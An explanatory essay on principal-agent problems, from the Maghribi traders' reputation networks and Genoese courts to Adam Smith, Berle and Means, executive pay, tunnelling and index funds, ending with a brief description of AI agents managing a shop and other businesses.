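A merchant in eleventh-century Egypt who shipped flax or pepper across the Mediterranean often had no court with power over the agent who received the goods. Much of the debate about how such merchants controlled their agents concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in the Maghrib, the part of North Africa west of Egypt. Many lived in Fustat, now part of Cairo, and they traded mainly with Tunisia and Sicily, which like Egypt were then under Muslim rule.

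Their letters survive because Jews in Fustat did not like to throw away paper that might carry the name of God. They put it in a synagogue storeroom known as the Cairo Geniza, and business letters went in with the religious texts. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about known traders, mostly letters between merchants and agents. Nobody had filed them, and no trader's correspondence is complete.

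One of the richest merchants, Yusuf ibn 'Awkal, sent about 54 tons of flax to the Tunisian port of Mahdia in a single year. Once he was running the business, he seems hardly ever to have left Cairo and Fustat. An agent in Mahdia could sell a bale for ten dinars and report eight, put too little effort into the sale, or disappear with the money. If the agent reported a low price, ibn 'Awkal could not easily tell whether the market was weak or the agent had been dishonest or careless.

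*The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) cites an estimate that about three-quarters of agency relations were "formal friendships", in which two merchants sold each other's goods without pay. This arrangement also gave the owner of the goods the least legal protection. An agent who cheated risked finding that nobody abroad would sell his own goods any more.

### Why shun somebody else's cheat?

The economic historian Avner Greif proposed in 1989 that the traders had formed a coalition. Members hired one another as agents and reported in their letters on how agents behaved. An agent who cheated one member could expect the others to stop employing him too. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) supports the idea with a simple game-theoretical model.

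The honesty condition is easier to meet when news of cheating spreads. In the earlier example, a manager earned 100 a year and could earn 60 elsewhere. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, stealing did not pay unless he could take more than 36. Now suppose that if he is caught, no one else in the trade will hire him, and he can earn only 20. Losing the post then costs him 9 × (100 − 20) = 720 instead of 360, so the limit doubles to 72 without the merchants raising his pay or inspecting him more often.

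In Greif's model, even merchants whom a known cheat has never harmed refuse to hire him, because he has less to lose by cheating than other agents do. Any agent can lose his job without cheating, for example when trade routes shift or his merchant goes bankrupt. An agent with a good reputation then finds another merchant to work for, but a known cheat doesn't. His past theft doesn't reveal a bad character, since all agents in the model are equally ready to cheat. Nor does anyone punish a merchant who hires him.

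Suppose that one post in five ends each year for reasons other than cheating. An agent with a good reputation can still count on 100 a year, so his limit stays at 72. A known cheat hired by one merchant earns his 100 only as long as that post lasts. If s is the chance that the post ends in any year, his future in it is worth d(1−s)/(1−d(1−s)) years' income instead of d/(1−d). With d = 0.9 and s = 0.2, that is about 2.6 years instead of nine, so his limit is 0.1 × 2.57 × 80, or about 21.

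If a cargo gives an agent the chance to steal 50, a cheat will take the money but an agent with a good reputation won't. A merchant would have to pay the cheat about 214 a year to keep him honest. So a merchant who expects everyone else to shun the cheat has a selfish reason to shun him too.

If merchants expect only the victim to react, however, a cheat can find work as easily as anyone else. He then has as much to lose by cheating as any other agent, so he is just as safe to hire. Each expectation is self-fulfilling, so we can't tell from the model which one the Maghribis held. The threat is also weaker when agents are hard to replace, because a merchant who would lose a season's trade while looking for a replacement may keep an agent he knows is dishonest.

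### The five disputed affairs

In the working paper *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie deny that any of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work. Greif answered them case by case and largely rejected their reading. The dispute is mainly about how to interpret letters concerning five affairs.

People accused Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained to Hayyim, a Sicilian trader he had done business with, that Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody had ever been so widely repudiated. In another letter he lamented that no one in those lands would join him in trade. Edwards and Ogilvie object that his accusers had gone to court, and that the charge was robbing the government. Greif replies that the word they read as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall or courtyard where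 people met, and that Abun only feared what might happen if the rumours reached the authorities.

Greif has the stronger argument in that exchange, but one of his footnotes weakens the example. It identifies the elder as Hayyim's father, who had died in Jerusalem. If so, Hayyim was avoiding a man who had supposedly robbed his family, as any victim might. Abun's complaint that everyone else avoided him too is better evidence of a coalition. Greif first wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily had cut ties with Abun, but Edwards and Ogilvie could trace the reaction only as far as Alexandria, 315 miles from Jerusalem. Greif now relies on the likelihood that Hayyim told his brothers in Sicily.

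Around 1040 Ya'qub ibn 'Allan of Fustat accused Yahya ben Musa, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yahya wrote that people had turned against him and that his debtors had conspired not to pay. According to Edwards and Ogilvie, the hostility followed a power of attorney unrelated to the sale, and the unpaid money was owed to the estate of Yahya's father. Greif points out that Ya'qub also brought the lawsuit, though one document calls him by another name, and that Yahya had to answer for his father's debts in any case.

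Edwards and Ogilvie regard this affair as proof that courts could discipline a distant agent. But Ya'qub had already appealed to the court several times without getting his money, and he now threatened to denounce Yahya to Jewish communities "in east and west". The legal papers and the gossip seem to have worked together, since the power of attorney stirred up Yahya's neighbours. Believing the charge also gave Yahya's debtors an excuse to keep his money. Yahya's name later appears on a list of people receiving communal charity.

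The other three affairs are less informative. Samhun ben Da'ud, a trader in Qayrawan in Tunisia, complained that letters condemning him had reached everyone and were ruining his reputation. Edwards and Ogilvie used a translation that says "everyone here", which would confine the damage to one town, but Greif found that a translator had added the word "here". Even without that word, the complaint shows that bad news travelled, but not whether anyone stopped employing Samhun.

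Around 1050 Maymun ben Khalfa wrote from Palermo to defend another merchant's agent there, and said the quarrel worried everyone. Greif thinks other traders worried because an agent with a bad name becomes riskier for all of them to use. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest the agent was a kind of public representative who looked after many merchants' goods. Greif doubts that he held such a post, but traders who used him would have worried about the quarrel even if they did not punish cheats together.

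Khalluf ben Musa, also in Palermo, sold a colleague's pepper at a low price and later got more for his own. He shared the gain with the colleague, though no law required it and he was planning to end their dealings. Greif infers that Khalluf was protecting his reputation among the other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to avoid trouble when ending a partnership, and note that the two men ended up in court. Gil dates the court case, which concerned the accounts, to twelve years later, so it does little to explain the gift. Khalluf may instead have shared the gain simply because he thought it was fair.

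In these five disputes, outsiders heard about the quarrel and cared, and in the cases of Abun and Yahya some of them seem to have acted on it. None of the five clearly shows a merchant giving up a useful agent because that agent had cheated someone else, which is the behaviour the model is meant to explain.

### Courts and gossip

The published version of the critics' article, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, is more moderate than its opening claim suggests. The critics accept that some of the traders belonged to a network of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements informally. But they argue that this network was not exclusive and had no clear membership, and that the traders also used courts, much as European merchants did. Greif replies that he never called the group exclusive. The two sides therefore agree that a trader's reputation mattered, and disagree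 mainly about how much the courts helped enforce agreements and whether Europe was different.

Counting agents can settle some of the disagreement about membership. About 2 per cent of the agents in Greif's sample were Muslims. The critics give examples of dealings with Muslims, but by Greif's count these involve six to ten agents or partners, compared with at least 550 Maghribi ones. The model predicts few Muslim agents, because an outsider who can't expect work from other members has less to lose by cheating. Shared religion and family ties could also explain the low number, though Jews and Muslims cooperated readily in other kinds of business.

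Greif also reviewed the critics' evidence on courts and found at most four disputes between Maghribi traders and their agents that reached a Jewish court, and none that a Muslim court had heard. Edwards and Ogilvie think many more are missing from the archive, because Muslim courts wrote in Arabic script and the Geniza was meant for papers in Hebrew letters. But the Geniza also holds many papers in Arabic script.

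Greif's best evidence that lawsuits against agents were rare, rather than missing from the surviving records, comes from a collection of 105 legal documents about partnerships. About 35 of them concern long-distance trade, and none is clearly a dispute with an agent. Of the other 70, which concern local crafts and commerce, 22 involve a dispute. If most lawsuits had been lost from the Geniza, the local ones should be missing too. Merchants may still have sued agents in the ports where the agents lived, and those courts may have kept the papers.

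The Jewish court's limited powers are better evidence of weakness than the small number of lawsuits. The court awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments. It could not check an agent's report for itself, and it had trouble catching people who had moved away. A small number of lawsuits is also consistent with a strong court, as Greif himself points out, because agents who fear the court will seldom cheat.

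One of the four cases shows how little legal action could do. Around 1075, Yahuda ibn Sighmar of Alexandria formed a partnership with Abraham ben Faraj without a written contract. For about ten years Abraham avoided him and sent neither accounts nor money. In 1085 Yahuda heard that Abraham was in Fustat and appointed someone to sue him there. The case is also a problem for Greif's argument about reputation, since ten years of gossip had not made Abraham pay. Greif notes that Abraham had made a large profit from Byzantine traders, which may have been worth more to him than his reputation.

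The historian Jessica Goldberg, whose work both sides use, measured how much space the merchants' letters gave to different subjects. About 15 per cent of the text discusses how other traders behaved, more than any other subject except the transactions themselves. Only about 1 per cent refers to legal action of any kind. Goldberg concluded that the merchant community did much of the enforcement, especially where agents were concerned, and that Edwards and Ogilvie had dismissed reputation too easily. She also found that Abun cleared his name but still had little success in finding new associates.

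Goldberg disagrees with Greif on some points. The letters refer more often to "our associates" than to Maghribis, and Goldberg suggests that this phrase covered Arab Jewish traders in general. Goldberg also gives Muslim rulers an important part in promoting trade. Greif says that his argument works for the wider group too. His model does apply to that group, but he is conceding something to the critics, who had doubted that the coalition had clear limits.

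Nobody can calculate from the letters how much agents took. Four lawsuits among hundreds of associates might mean that most agents were honest, or that merchants seldom discovered the cheating.

### Contracts and courts in Italy

Greif contrasts the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa, who became important in the twelfth century. Genoese merchants had notaries record their agreements with agents, and tens of thousands of these contracts survive. In one case Genoa's consuls, the city's magistrates, authorised a forced sale of goods to repay a loan. In another document a witness answers questions about prices in the overseas market where an agent had been trading. Wives signed some loan contracts so that their property could serve as security. A fifteenth-century Venetian merchant sued agents in the commercial court three times and won each time, once gaining a claim on part of a defaulter's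 palace.

The honesty condition implies that a court that makes a cheat repay what he stole is most useful when cheating is easy to prove. The witness who testified about prices was therefore valuable, because such evidence could prove a theft that a merchant otherwise only suspected. According to Greif, Jewish and Muslim courts would not have admitted some of the evidence that European courts used to check an agent's accounts.

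Genoese merchants told outsiders much less about bad agents. A historian who studied the Brignole family's archive found thousands of sixteenth-century letters, none of which disclosed the details of a deal to outsiders. Keeping quiet could help a merchant who hoped to win in court, because an agent whom others still employed was more likely to be able to pay.

Greif also found that 71 per cent of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in his sample were both merchants and agents, compared with 21 per cent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. A trader who sold other people's goods while they sold his was in effect posting a bond, because they could withhold his goods if he cheated.

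Italian and Maghribi merchants also differed in their use of family firms. From the thirteenth century, Italian families pooled their capital permanently and employed agents from outside the family for years at a time. Maghribi relatives often worked together but usually kept separate accounts. Greif's explanation is that agents keep their posts longer in a long-lived firm, which matters most where only the employer punishes a cheat. With 60 as the outside income, p = 0.1 and one post in five ending each year, the limit is about 10. If a family firm reduces the share of posts ending each year to one in twenty, the limit rises to about 24. For a Maghribi agent who could always find another post, the limit was 72 in either case, so a family firm would have done little to keep him honest.

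The critics doubt that anyone can compare the two societies like this. The Genoese evidence comes from contracts kept by notaries and the Maghribi evidence from letters kept in the Geniza, so the Genoese are bound to look more reliant on law and the Maghribis on informal communication. Greif answers that merchants who relied on contracts would leave contracts behind. Both points have some force. But his comparison of outsiders is less exact than it looks, because the Maghribi figure of 2 per cent counts only Muslims, whereas a Genoese figure of 33 per cent for 1190 to 1192 counts everyone in long-distance trade who came from abroad or even from a nearby town.

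Greif traces the contrast partly to culture. He argues that Jewish and Muslim teaching made each person answerable for wrongs done by others in the community, while Christian teaching of the time put the individual first. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* finds no evidence that the Maghribis were more collectivist than Europeans. Comparing just two groups can hardly settle the question, because their courts also differed and the Maghribis in Egypt had the close ties common among immigrants. Greif does not claim that either system was more efficient, and thinks the Maghribis were probably more successful at first.

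In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the Armenian merchants of New Julfa, a suburb of Isfahan in Persia, gave capital to travelling agents under a contract known as a commenda. The agent took a share of the profit, and the investor bore the loss if the goods sank. Most of the agents came from the same small community. The historian Sebouh Aslanian has argued that letters about agents' conduct helped to keep them honest, as among the Maghribis, but that the merchants also had an assembly in New Julfa to judge disputes. An agent trading in India might be a year's journey from the assembly, but he still had reason to be honest because his family and future employers were in New Julfa.

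### When a bad name is not enough

Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out in *Sustaining Cooperation* that the threat of exclusion works best in small groups whose members can see accurately what the others do. Theorists have described a cruder way to keep people honest in large groups, where people know less about one another's past. Anyone who has been cheated stops cooperating, the people he then deals with stop too, and the breakdown spreads. Fear of this breakdown could deter cheating, but causing it would be a ruinous way for merchants to punish one agent.

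False accusations also weaken the threat. The leader of the Jews in North Africa reassured Yahya that Ya'qub had made false claims before and that people remembered such things. Where people do not remember, an agent may lose his reputation even if he is honest. If this happens to one honest agent in twenty each year, the limit of 72 falls to about 47, because honesty does less to protect an agent's future. A merchant who can ruin an agent with a letter may also be tempted to demand favours in return for not sending it.

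Agents could also collude, as a reeve and a bailiff could on a medieval manor. A merchant in Fustat judged a reported price partly by what other people wrote from the same port, and agents named witnesses who could confirm their reports. Neither check would work if the traders in the port agreed to report the same low price. If the chance of discovery fell from one in ten to one in fifty, the limit would drop from 72 to about 14, even if every merchant shunned proven cheats. Successful collusion would have left little trace in the letters, because the colluding traders would have written them.

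The threat of exclusion does not deter an agent who no longer needs the group. East India Company servants who had made their fortunes could go home without looking for another post in Asia. Among the Maghribis, Abraham ben Saadya sent his brother to Fustat with goods to sell. The authorities seized the goods because they suspected the brother of helping a debtor run away. The brother eventually got the goods back by bribing officials. Abraham then had to ask the Jewish court to help him recover them from his brother, though he said that all the Maghribis in Egypt knew the story.

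## Did Adam Smith's warning about company directors come true for modern shareholders?

A Maghribi merchant could choose his own agents and refuse to use one again, but a shareholder in a large company can rarely do either with its managers. In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith predicted that directors would serve such owners badly. He compared the joint-stock company with an ordinary partnership. A partner could lose everything he owned if the business failed, while a shareholder could lose only what he had put in. A partner also needed the other partners' consent to sell his place to an outsider, while a shareholder could sell to anyone.

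Smith thought shareholders' freedom from trouble and serious risk attracted people who would never have risked their fortunes in a partnership. Joint-stock companies could therefore raise enormous sums, and the South Sea Company had a capital of more than £33 million. But most shareholders knew nothing about the business and contentedly took whatever dividend the directors chose to pay.

Smith wrote that company directors were "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own" and would not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over theirs. He compared them to a rich man's stewards, who consider small savings beneath their master's dignity and so excuse themselves from making any. He concluded that some negligence and waste were inevitable.

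### Smith's evidence

The Royal African Company lost its monopoly of English trade with West Africa after the revolution of 1688. Private traders then outcompeted it, although for some years they had to pay a 10 per cent duty towards the upkeep of its forts. The South Sea Company could send one ship a year to trade in Spanish America. Of its ten voyages, one made a good profit and almost all the others lost money. The company's agents blamed Spanish officials, but Smith mostly blamed the agents, some of whom had reportedly made a fortune in a single year. He also cited a French author's list of 55 joint-stock companies that had failed since 1600 despite having monopolies, though he noted that two or three of them did not belong on it.

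Smith thought a joint-stock company could succeed without a monopoly only in banking, insurance, canals, and supplying water to a great city. Managers in these trades could follow fixed rules, so their inattention mattered less. He also allowed that the Hudson's Bay Company had done fairly well with a monopoly, a small capital and about 120 employees. It had so few owners that they could watch it almost as closely as partners would.

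Most of the failed companies Smith cited were overseas traders, which had to rely on distant agents and sometimes pay for forts. Their failures are better evidence about long-distance trade than about joint-stock companies in general. By Smith's rule, shareholders should have lost their money in steel, cars, medicines and software. But Ma and Shleifer (2025) write in *The Invention of Corporate Governance* that investors have usually got their money back, often with a handsome return.

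### Who chose the directors?

By the 1920s many American companies had far more shareholders than any Smith had known. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, examined who controlled these companies. Means (1931) had set out the figures in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. He listed the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929, which held nearly half the assets of all such companies, and tried to find out who really had the power to choose each company's board of directors.

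| Who chose the board | Share of companies | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| The managers, with no dominant shareholder | 44% | 58% |
| People with a small stake and a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| A large minority shareholder | 23% | 14% |
| A majority shareholder | 5% | 2% |
| The owners of nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver | 1% | negligible |

The Pennsylvania Railroad was the extreme case of dispersed ownership. Its largest shareholder held 0.34 per cent of the stock, and the top twenty held 2.7 per cent. A shareholder could ignore the annual election, travel to the meeting and be outvoted, or sign a proxy, a form that handed the vote to a committee. The existing managers appointed the committee, so in practice they chose their own successors.

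The main legal device was the pyramid, in which one company holds a controlling stake in a second, which holds a controlling stake in a third. The Van Sweringen brothers invested less than $20 million and used a pyramid to control eight large railways with assets of over $2 billion.

Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies. For the rest he relied on newspaper reports and, in some cases, on what people on Wall Street believed. He usually treated a holding of about 20 per cent as enough for control, but this was a rough threshold. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. held only 14.5 per cent of Standard Oil of Indiana, yet he won 65 per cent of the votes cast and forced out its chairman. Shareholders in the Childs restaurant chain also removed their managers.

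Later researchers found more large shareholders than Berle and Means's book had led people to expect. The legal scholars Cheffins and Bank reviewed the argument and concluded that American corporate ownership has never followed a single pattern, but that the separation of ownership and control described in the book is still a fair starting point.

Means's table shows only who was in a position to take the shareholders' money. Berle and Means expected managers to divert profits to themselves and doubted that markets would stop them. Ma and Shleifer explain why diversion is so hard to deter with pay. A manager who wastes a dollar of the company's money on a grander office may get only a few cents' worth of pleasure from it, so owning a few per cent of the shares could be enough to discourage him. But a manager who pockets a dollar gains the whole dollar, far more than he loses as the owner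 of a few per cent of the shares.

Under the honesty condition, even very high pay would not prevent large thefts. Suppose a chief executive earns $17.7 million a year and could earn $5 million elsewhere. If all future years together again count as much as nine years' income today, losing the post would cost 9 × $12.7 million, or about $114 million. If the chance of discovery is one in ten and dismissal is the only penalty, stealing pays when the sum is above about $11.4 million. Many large companies handle more than that in a day. Berle and Means therefore put their hope in the law. Congress passed new securities laws soon after their book appeared, though the book's influence on them is unclear.

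### The price of a perk

Jensen and Meckling's three-part definition of agency cost applies to every owner in this history, but the law plays almost no part in their 1976 model. They asked what happens when the owner of a whole company sells part of it and stays on as manager. A sole owner who spends £1 of the company's money on a perk loses £1. After selling 80 per cent of the shares, the same person loses only 20p, and the other shareholders lose 80p.

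Suppose a company would be worth £1,000,000 if its founder took no perks. Each perk costs the company £20,000. The first is worth £25,000 to the founder, and the next five are worth £15,000, £9,000, £6,000, £4,500 and £3,000. A sole owner takes only the first. After selling 80 per cent of the shares, the founder pays £4,000 towards each perk and so takes five. The last column shows the result if an auditor costing £15,000 could limit the founder to two perks.

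| | Owns 100% | Owns 20% | Owns 20%, with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of perks | £20,000 | £100,000 | £40,000 |
| Cost of auditor | – | – | £15,000 |
| Value of the company | £980,000 | £900,000 | £945,000 |
| Value of the perks to the founder | £25,000 | £59,500 | £40,000 |
| Founder's shares, sale money and perks | £1,005,000 | £959,500 | £985,000 |

The founder bears the whole loss. Buyers who expect five perks will pay £720,000 for 80 per cent of the company, not the £784,000 that stake would be worth if the founder went on behaving like a sole owner. The founder ends up £45,500 worse off, and will sell only if using the cash for something else would bring a gain of more than that.

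The founder would therefore welcome an auditor. Jensen and Meckling call the expense monitoring if the shareholders hire the auditor, and bonding if the founder does so to reassure buyers. Who hires the auditor makes no difference to the founder in this example, because buyers allow for the fee when they set their price. One extra perk remains despite the audit because it would cost too much to prevent. The remaining loss from that perk is the third part of agency cost.

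The model assumes that outside shares carry no votes and that buyers guess correctly. If they guess wrongly, they overpay. Most chief executives of large companies also never owned the whole firm, so they did not bear the loss when its founders sold. But someone who buys a share in a company with notoriously greedy managers still pays less for it and may earn a normal return.

A small percentage can also be a lot of money to the person who holds it. Ma and Shleifer imagine a chief executive whose entire fortune is 5 per cent of a $1 billion company. If he wastes $100 million of its money on a hopeless expansion, he loses $5 million, a tenth of his fortune, which few people would give up to run a bigger company. But he would lose only $5,000 by spending $100,000 of the company's money on himself, so his shares protect better against huge mistakes than against small luxuries.

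### How much do executives take?

Pay is the easiest part of managers' income to measure. Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005), in *The Growth of Executive Pay*, added up what American public companies paid their five highest-paid executives. The total rose from 5 per cent of the companies' earnings in 1993–95 to about 10 per cent in 2001–03. Weak profits in 2001 exaggerate the rise, but the figures still put a rough ceiling on how much these executives captured through pay. If they had worked for nothing, earnings before tax would have been about a tenth higher. An Irish landlord with an old lease could lose several times that share to a middleman.

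Shareholders had to pay something for capable executives, but economists disagree about how much was necessary. Bebchuk and Fried argue that executive pay is partly a symptom of the agency problem, because managers influence the boards that set it. In their view, some of the pay is income that managers have captured from shareholders. *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States* presents the opposing case, citing the advisory votes on pay that American companies had to hold from 2011. In the first year, shareholders at more than 98 per cent of large companies approved the pay.

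The votes are weak evidence that pay was no higher than it needed to be. A shareholder may vote yes because the company is doing well, or because a public quarrel with the chief executive would cost more than the excess pay.

Defenders of high pay also argue that bigger companies need better managers. That fits the period since the 1970s, but in the thirty years before that, executive pay grew by only 0.8 per cent a year after inflation, even though companies were growing fast. Either talent became scarcer after that or something else had held pay down earlier.

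Median pay for chief executives in a recent survey of S&P 500 companies was $17.7 million in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *How AP and Equilar calculated CEO pay* (2026). Median perks were $310,369, less than 2 per cent of that, so the carpets and company jets of the 1976 model are now a minor issue. Some perks also benefit the company. A quarter of S&P 500 chief executives now receive personal or home security, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). The same paper warns that reported pay is an estimate made on the day of the award, not money received.

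Smith's warning matters most for Elon Musk's pay at Tesla. The average S&P 500 chief executive earned $22.8 million in 2025 excluding Musk and $340.1 million including him, according to trade union figures in Canadian HR Reporter's *Including Elon Musk, average S&P 500 CEO pay explodes to $340.1 million*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts his pay at $132.3 billion, all in shares he will receive only if Tesla meets ambitious targets over ten years. Fortune (2026) gives $158.4 billion, for an award that the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated after years of litigation. If the targets are hard enough, Tesla's shareholders may gain far more than they pay. We would need to know what Musk would have done for less pay to judge whether they overpaid.

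### The quiet life

Smith worried more about neglect than theft, and Jensen and Meckling also suspected that perks were a lesser problem than neglect. They thought a manager with few shares might avoid promising new ventures simply because they were too much trouble.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, tested what managers do when shareholders have less control over them. In a hostile takeover, an outsider buys control of a company against its managers' wishes and usually replaces them. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made such takeovers harder. Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were, so the researchers could compare factories in the same place whose owners were subject to different laws.

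Bertrand and Mullainathan found that protected companies raised wages after the laws passed, especially for white-collar staff. These companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. Since they opened fewer plants, their managers seem to have wanted to avoid the unpleasantness of closing factories and arguing over pay rather than to build empires. In an earlier study, *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated the rise in wages at 1 to 2 per cent, or about $500 a year.

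The shareholders lost money here, but much of it went to employees. The managers gained only an easier job, which may have been worth far less to them than it cost the owners. The laws may also have made less difference than the study assumes, because many companies had already adopted other defences against takeovers.

Competition can partly replace takeovers as a check on managers. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that anti-takeover laws hurt performance only in industries with little competition. Elsewhere, a company whose managers let costs rise would presumably have lost business to its rivals. Smith had similarly observed that companies with monopolies could survive a good deal of waste.

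### When the largest owner is the problem

In most countries the typical large company has a controlling shareholder, often a family. The small shareholders are then the absentee owners, and they have to worry about the controlling shareholder. That shareholder can make the company buy supplies from his private firm at inflated prices, or sell that firm a valuable building cheaply. Economists call this tunnelling.

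Ownership pyramids, in which one company controls another, make it more tempting for a controlling family to divert money from outside shareholders. A family that owns 51 per cent of one company, which owns 51 per cent of a second, controls both but has a claim on only 26 per cent of the second company's profits. If the family moves £1 from the second company to a business it owns outright, it gains £1 and loses 26p. The outside shareholders of the two companies lose the other 74p.

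Researchers rarely see such transfers directly, so they look at what people pay for control. Some companies have two kinds of share with similar rights to dividends but different voting rights. If the shares with more votes sell for much more, buyers probably expect control to bring them something the other shareholders don't get. Ma and Shleifer report that this price gap is larger in countries where the law protects investors poorly. They conclude that tunnelling, rather than laziness or perks, was the main problem in much of the world outside the United States.

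Unlike pay figures, the premium for control captures transfers that never appear in the accounts. But it measures theft imperfectly, because a buyer may also pay for prestige or for the chance to run the company better.

### What did shareholders receive?

The longest series of returns suggests that absentee shareholders did very well. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) calculate in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* that American shares returned 6.6 per cent a year after inflation from 1900 to 2025, compared with 1.6 per cent for government bonds. A dollar put into shares in 1900, with all dividends reinvested, would have grown to $3,296 at 1900 prices, against $7.50 in bonds. Shares beat bonds and short-term government debt in all 21 countries with unbroken records.

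The 21 countries do not include places such as Russia and China, where revolutions wiped out the shareholders. The figures are also before taxes and brokers' fees. And shareholders earned part of the return by bearing risk, since shares or bonds lost more than 70 per cent of their real value in several periods. Still, the returns could hardly have been this good if managers had taken most of what companies earned and shareholders had not expected it.

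But if American shares had returned one percentage point more each year, the dollar would have grown to about $10,700. Losing 1 per cent a year to managers would therefore have cost a family that kept its shares throughout more than two-thirds of its final wealth, and the loss would have been almost impossible to notice in any one year. Nobody knows whether the true loss was larger or smaller.

We also cannot find it by comparing returns between countries. From 1960 to 2025, shares in emerging markets returned 10.9 per cent a year in dollars, against 9.6 per cent in developed ones. Investors in many emerging markets had weaker legal protection, but they also paid less for their shares, as Jensen and Meckling's model predicts. Where buyers expect tunnelling, the cost falls on founders, who cannot sell shares at a good price, and on businesses that never start because they cannot raise money.

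### What protected shareholders who stayed at home?

An Irish landlord or a Jamaican planter had to protect himself, but a modern shareholder can rely partly on other people. A public company has to publish accounts, and an outside auditor has to check them. Analysts, journalists and rival investors then read the accounts for their own purposes, and the share price reflects much of what they find. Even shareholders who never open an annual report benefit from this work.

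Paying managers in shares, however, gives them a reason to publish misleading accounts. Jensen had long championed such pay, but after the internet bubble of the late 1990s he warned that managers of companies with overpriced shares would manipulate profits and make bad acquisitions to keep the price up. Lionetto de' Rossi had hidden bad loans at the Medici's Lyons branch for a share of the reported profit. An American executive with share options could gain far more from a false report. The energy company Enron published misleading accounts for years before it collapsed in 2001, even though the accounts were audited.

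Courts are most useful against self-dealing. Managers in the United States owe shareholders a legal duty of loyalty, and Ma and Shleifer give this duty and the securities laws much of the credit for keeping tunnelling rare there. But judges can recognise a half-price sale to the chief executive's brother more easily than a lazy decision or an unnecessary merger. American courts mostly leave honest business decisions alone, so they offer little protection against the negligence Smith had in mind.

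Takeovers can correct some of the mismanagement that courts leave alone. If bad management depresses the share price, an outsider can buy the company cheaply, replace the managers and profit from the recovery. During the 1980s, 143 of the 500 companies on *Fortune*'s list of the largest in America lost their independence. The threat of takeovers weakens when managers obtain legal protection against them. A takeover can also be a form of mismanagement, when an executive spends his own shareholders' money on an acquisition so that he can run a bigger company.

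Shareholders' freedom to sell, which Smith thought made them careless, also makes takeovers possible. It does less for the individual seller, because once everyone knows that the managers are wasting money, the price has already fallen and the seller takes the loss. But sales let a buyer gather enough votes to take control. This works only if votes come with the shares. In 1925 the bank Dillon, Read controlled Dodge Brothers, a $130 million car maker, with less than $2.25 million of voting stock. The founders of Alphabet and Meta likewise hold shares with extra votes, so an outsider could buy most of either company and still not control it.

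Large investors have the votes and a reason to use them. A shareholder with 10 per cent of a company gets a tenth of any gain in its value, which may easily cover the cost of a campaign, while someone with a hundred shares would be wasting their time. Lenders can also discipline managers, who must pay interest whether they want to or not. But a big enough shareholder may start tunnelling, or diverting the company's wealth to themselves. A 1988 study of large American companies found that performance tended to improve as managers owned more of the shares, then seemed to decline once they owned so much that nobody could challenge them.

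Ma and Shleifer argue that incentive pay and takeovers work only where the law already prevents theft. Where it doesn't, small investors stay away and families keep control. Companies with thousands of absentee owners have therefore survived mainly where those owners were fairly safe, and their good record does not show that scattered ownership would work elsewhere.

### Index funds as absentee owners

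Many people now invest through an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a published list instead of choosing among them. This adds another manager between the owner and the business. The saver owns part of the fund, the fund holds the shares, and the firm that runs the fund usually votes them.

In 2019 the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that the three biggest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. If they acted together, they would exceed the 20 per cent that Means usually counted as control. Ownership is much less scattered than it was at the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1929, but the new large shareholders, like the directors Smith warned about, manage other people's money.

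Bebchuk and Hirst argue that firms that run index funds have little reason to supervise companies closely. Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of a company's shares and charges savers 0.05 per cent a year. If the firm persuades the company to make changes that raise the share price by 1 per cent, the savers gain $10 million, but the firm's fees rise by only $5,000 a year. The firm doesn't gain customers from rival funds either, because they own shares in the same company and do just as well. It may also want the company's business, such as running its employees' pension plan, and so prefer not to annoy its managers.

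An index fund also can't sell a badly run company while that company remains in its index. The fund loses one of the ordinary shareholder's protections, but it gains a long-term interest in how the company performs. One research team can cover thousands of holdings, so the research costs little per company. Index funds can also be useful without starting campaigns themselves. When a more active investor starts one, their votes may decide the result, as the small shareholders' votes did for Rockefeller.

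Some fund firms now let savers choose among voting policies. Few savers are likely to study the choices because, as Smith argued, most people buy shares so that they don't have to think about the business. They get very cheap diversification, and for many the saving in fees is probably worth more than any closer supervision they have given up.

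## How far are AI systems already running businesses?

Someone who saves through an index fund relies on several layers of human managers, but at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna does the manager's job. Luna decides what to stock, sets the prices and hires the staff, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a job over many steps. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI by having it run businesses, opened the shop in April 2026. It has also put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and several radio stations, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026).

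In an AI-run firm, people or institutions own the business, but an AI makes the main decisions, including what to sell and how to spend the money. Most uses of AI in business are much more limited. An AI that advises may suggest a price, but a person decides whether to charge it. An AI that carries out tasks may write an advertisement or answer a complaint after a person has decided what the business sells.

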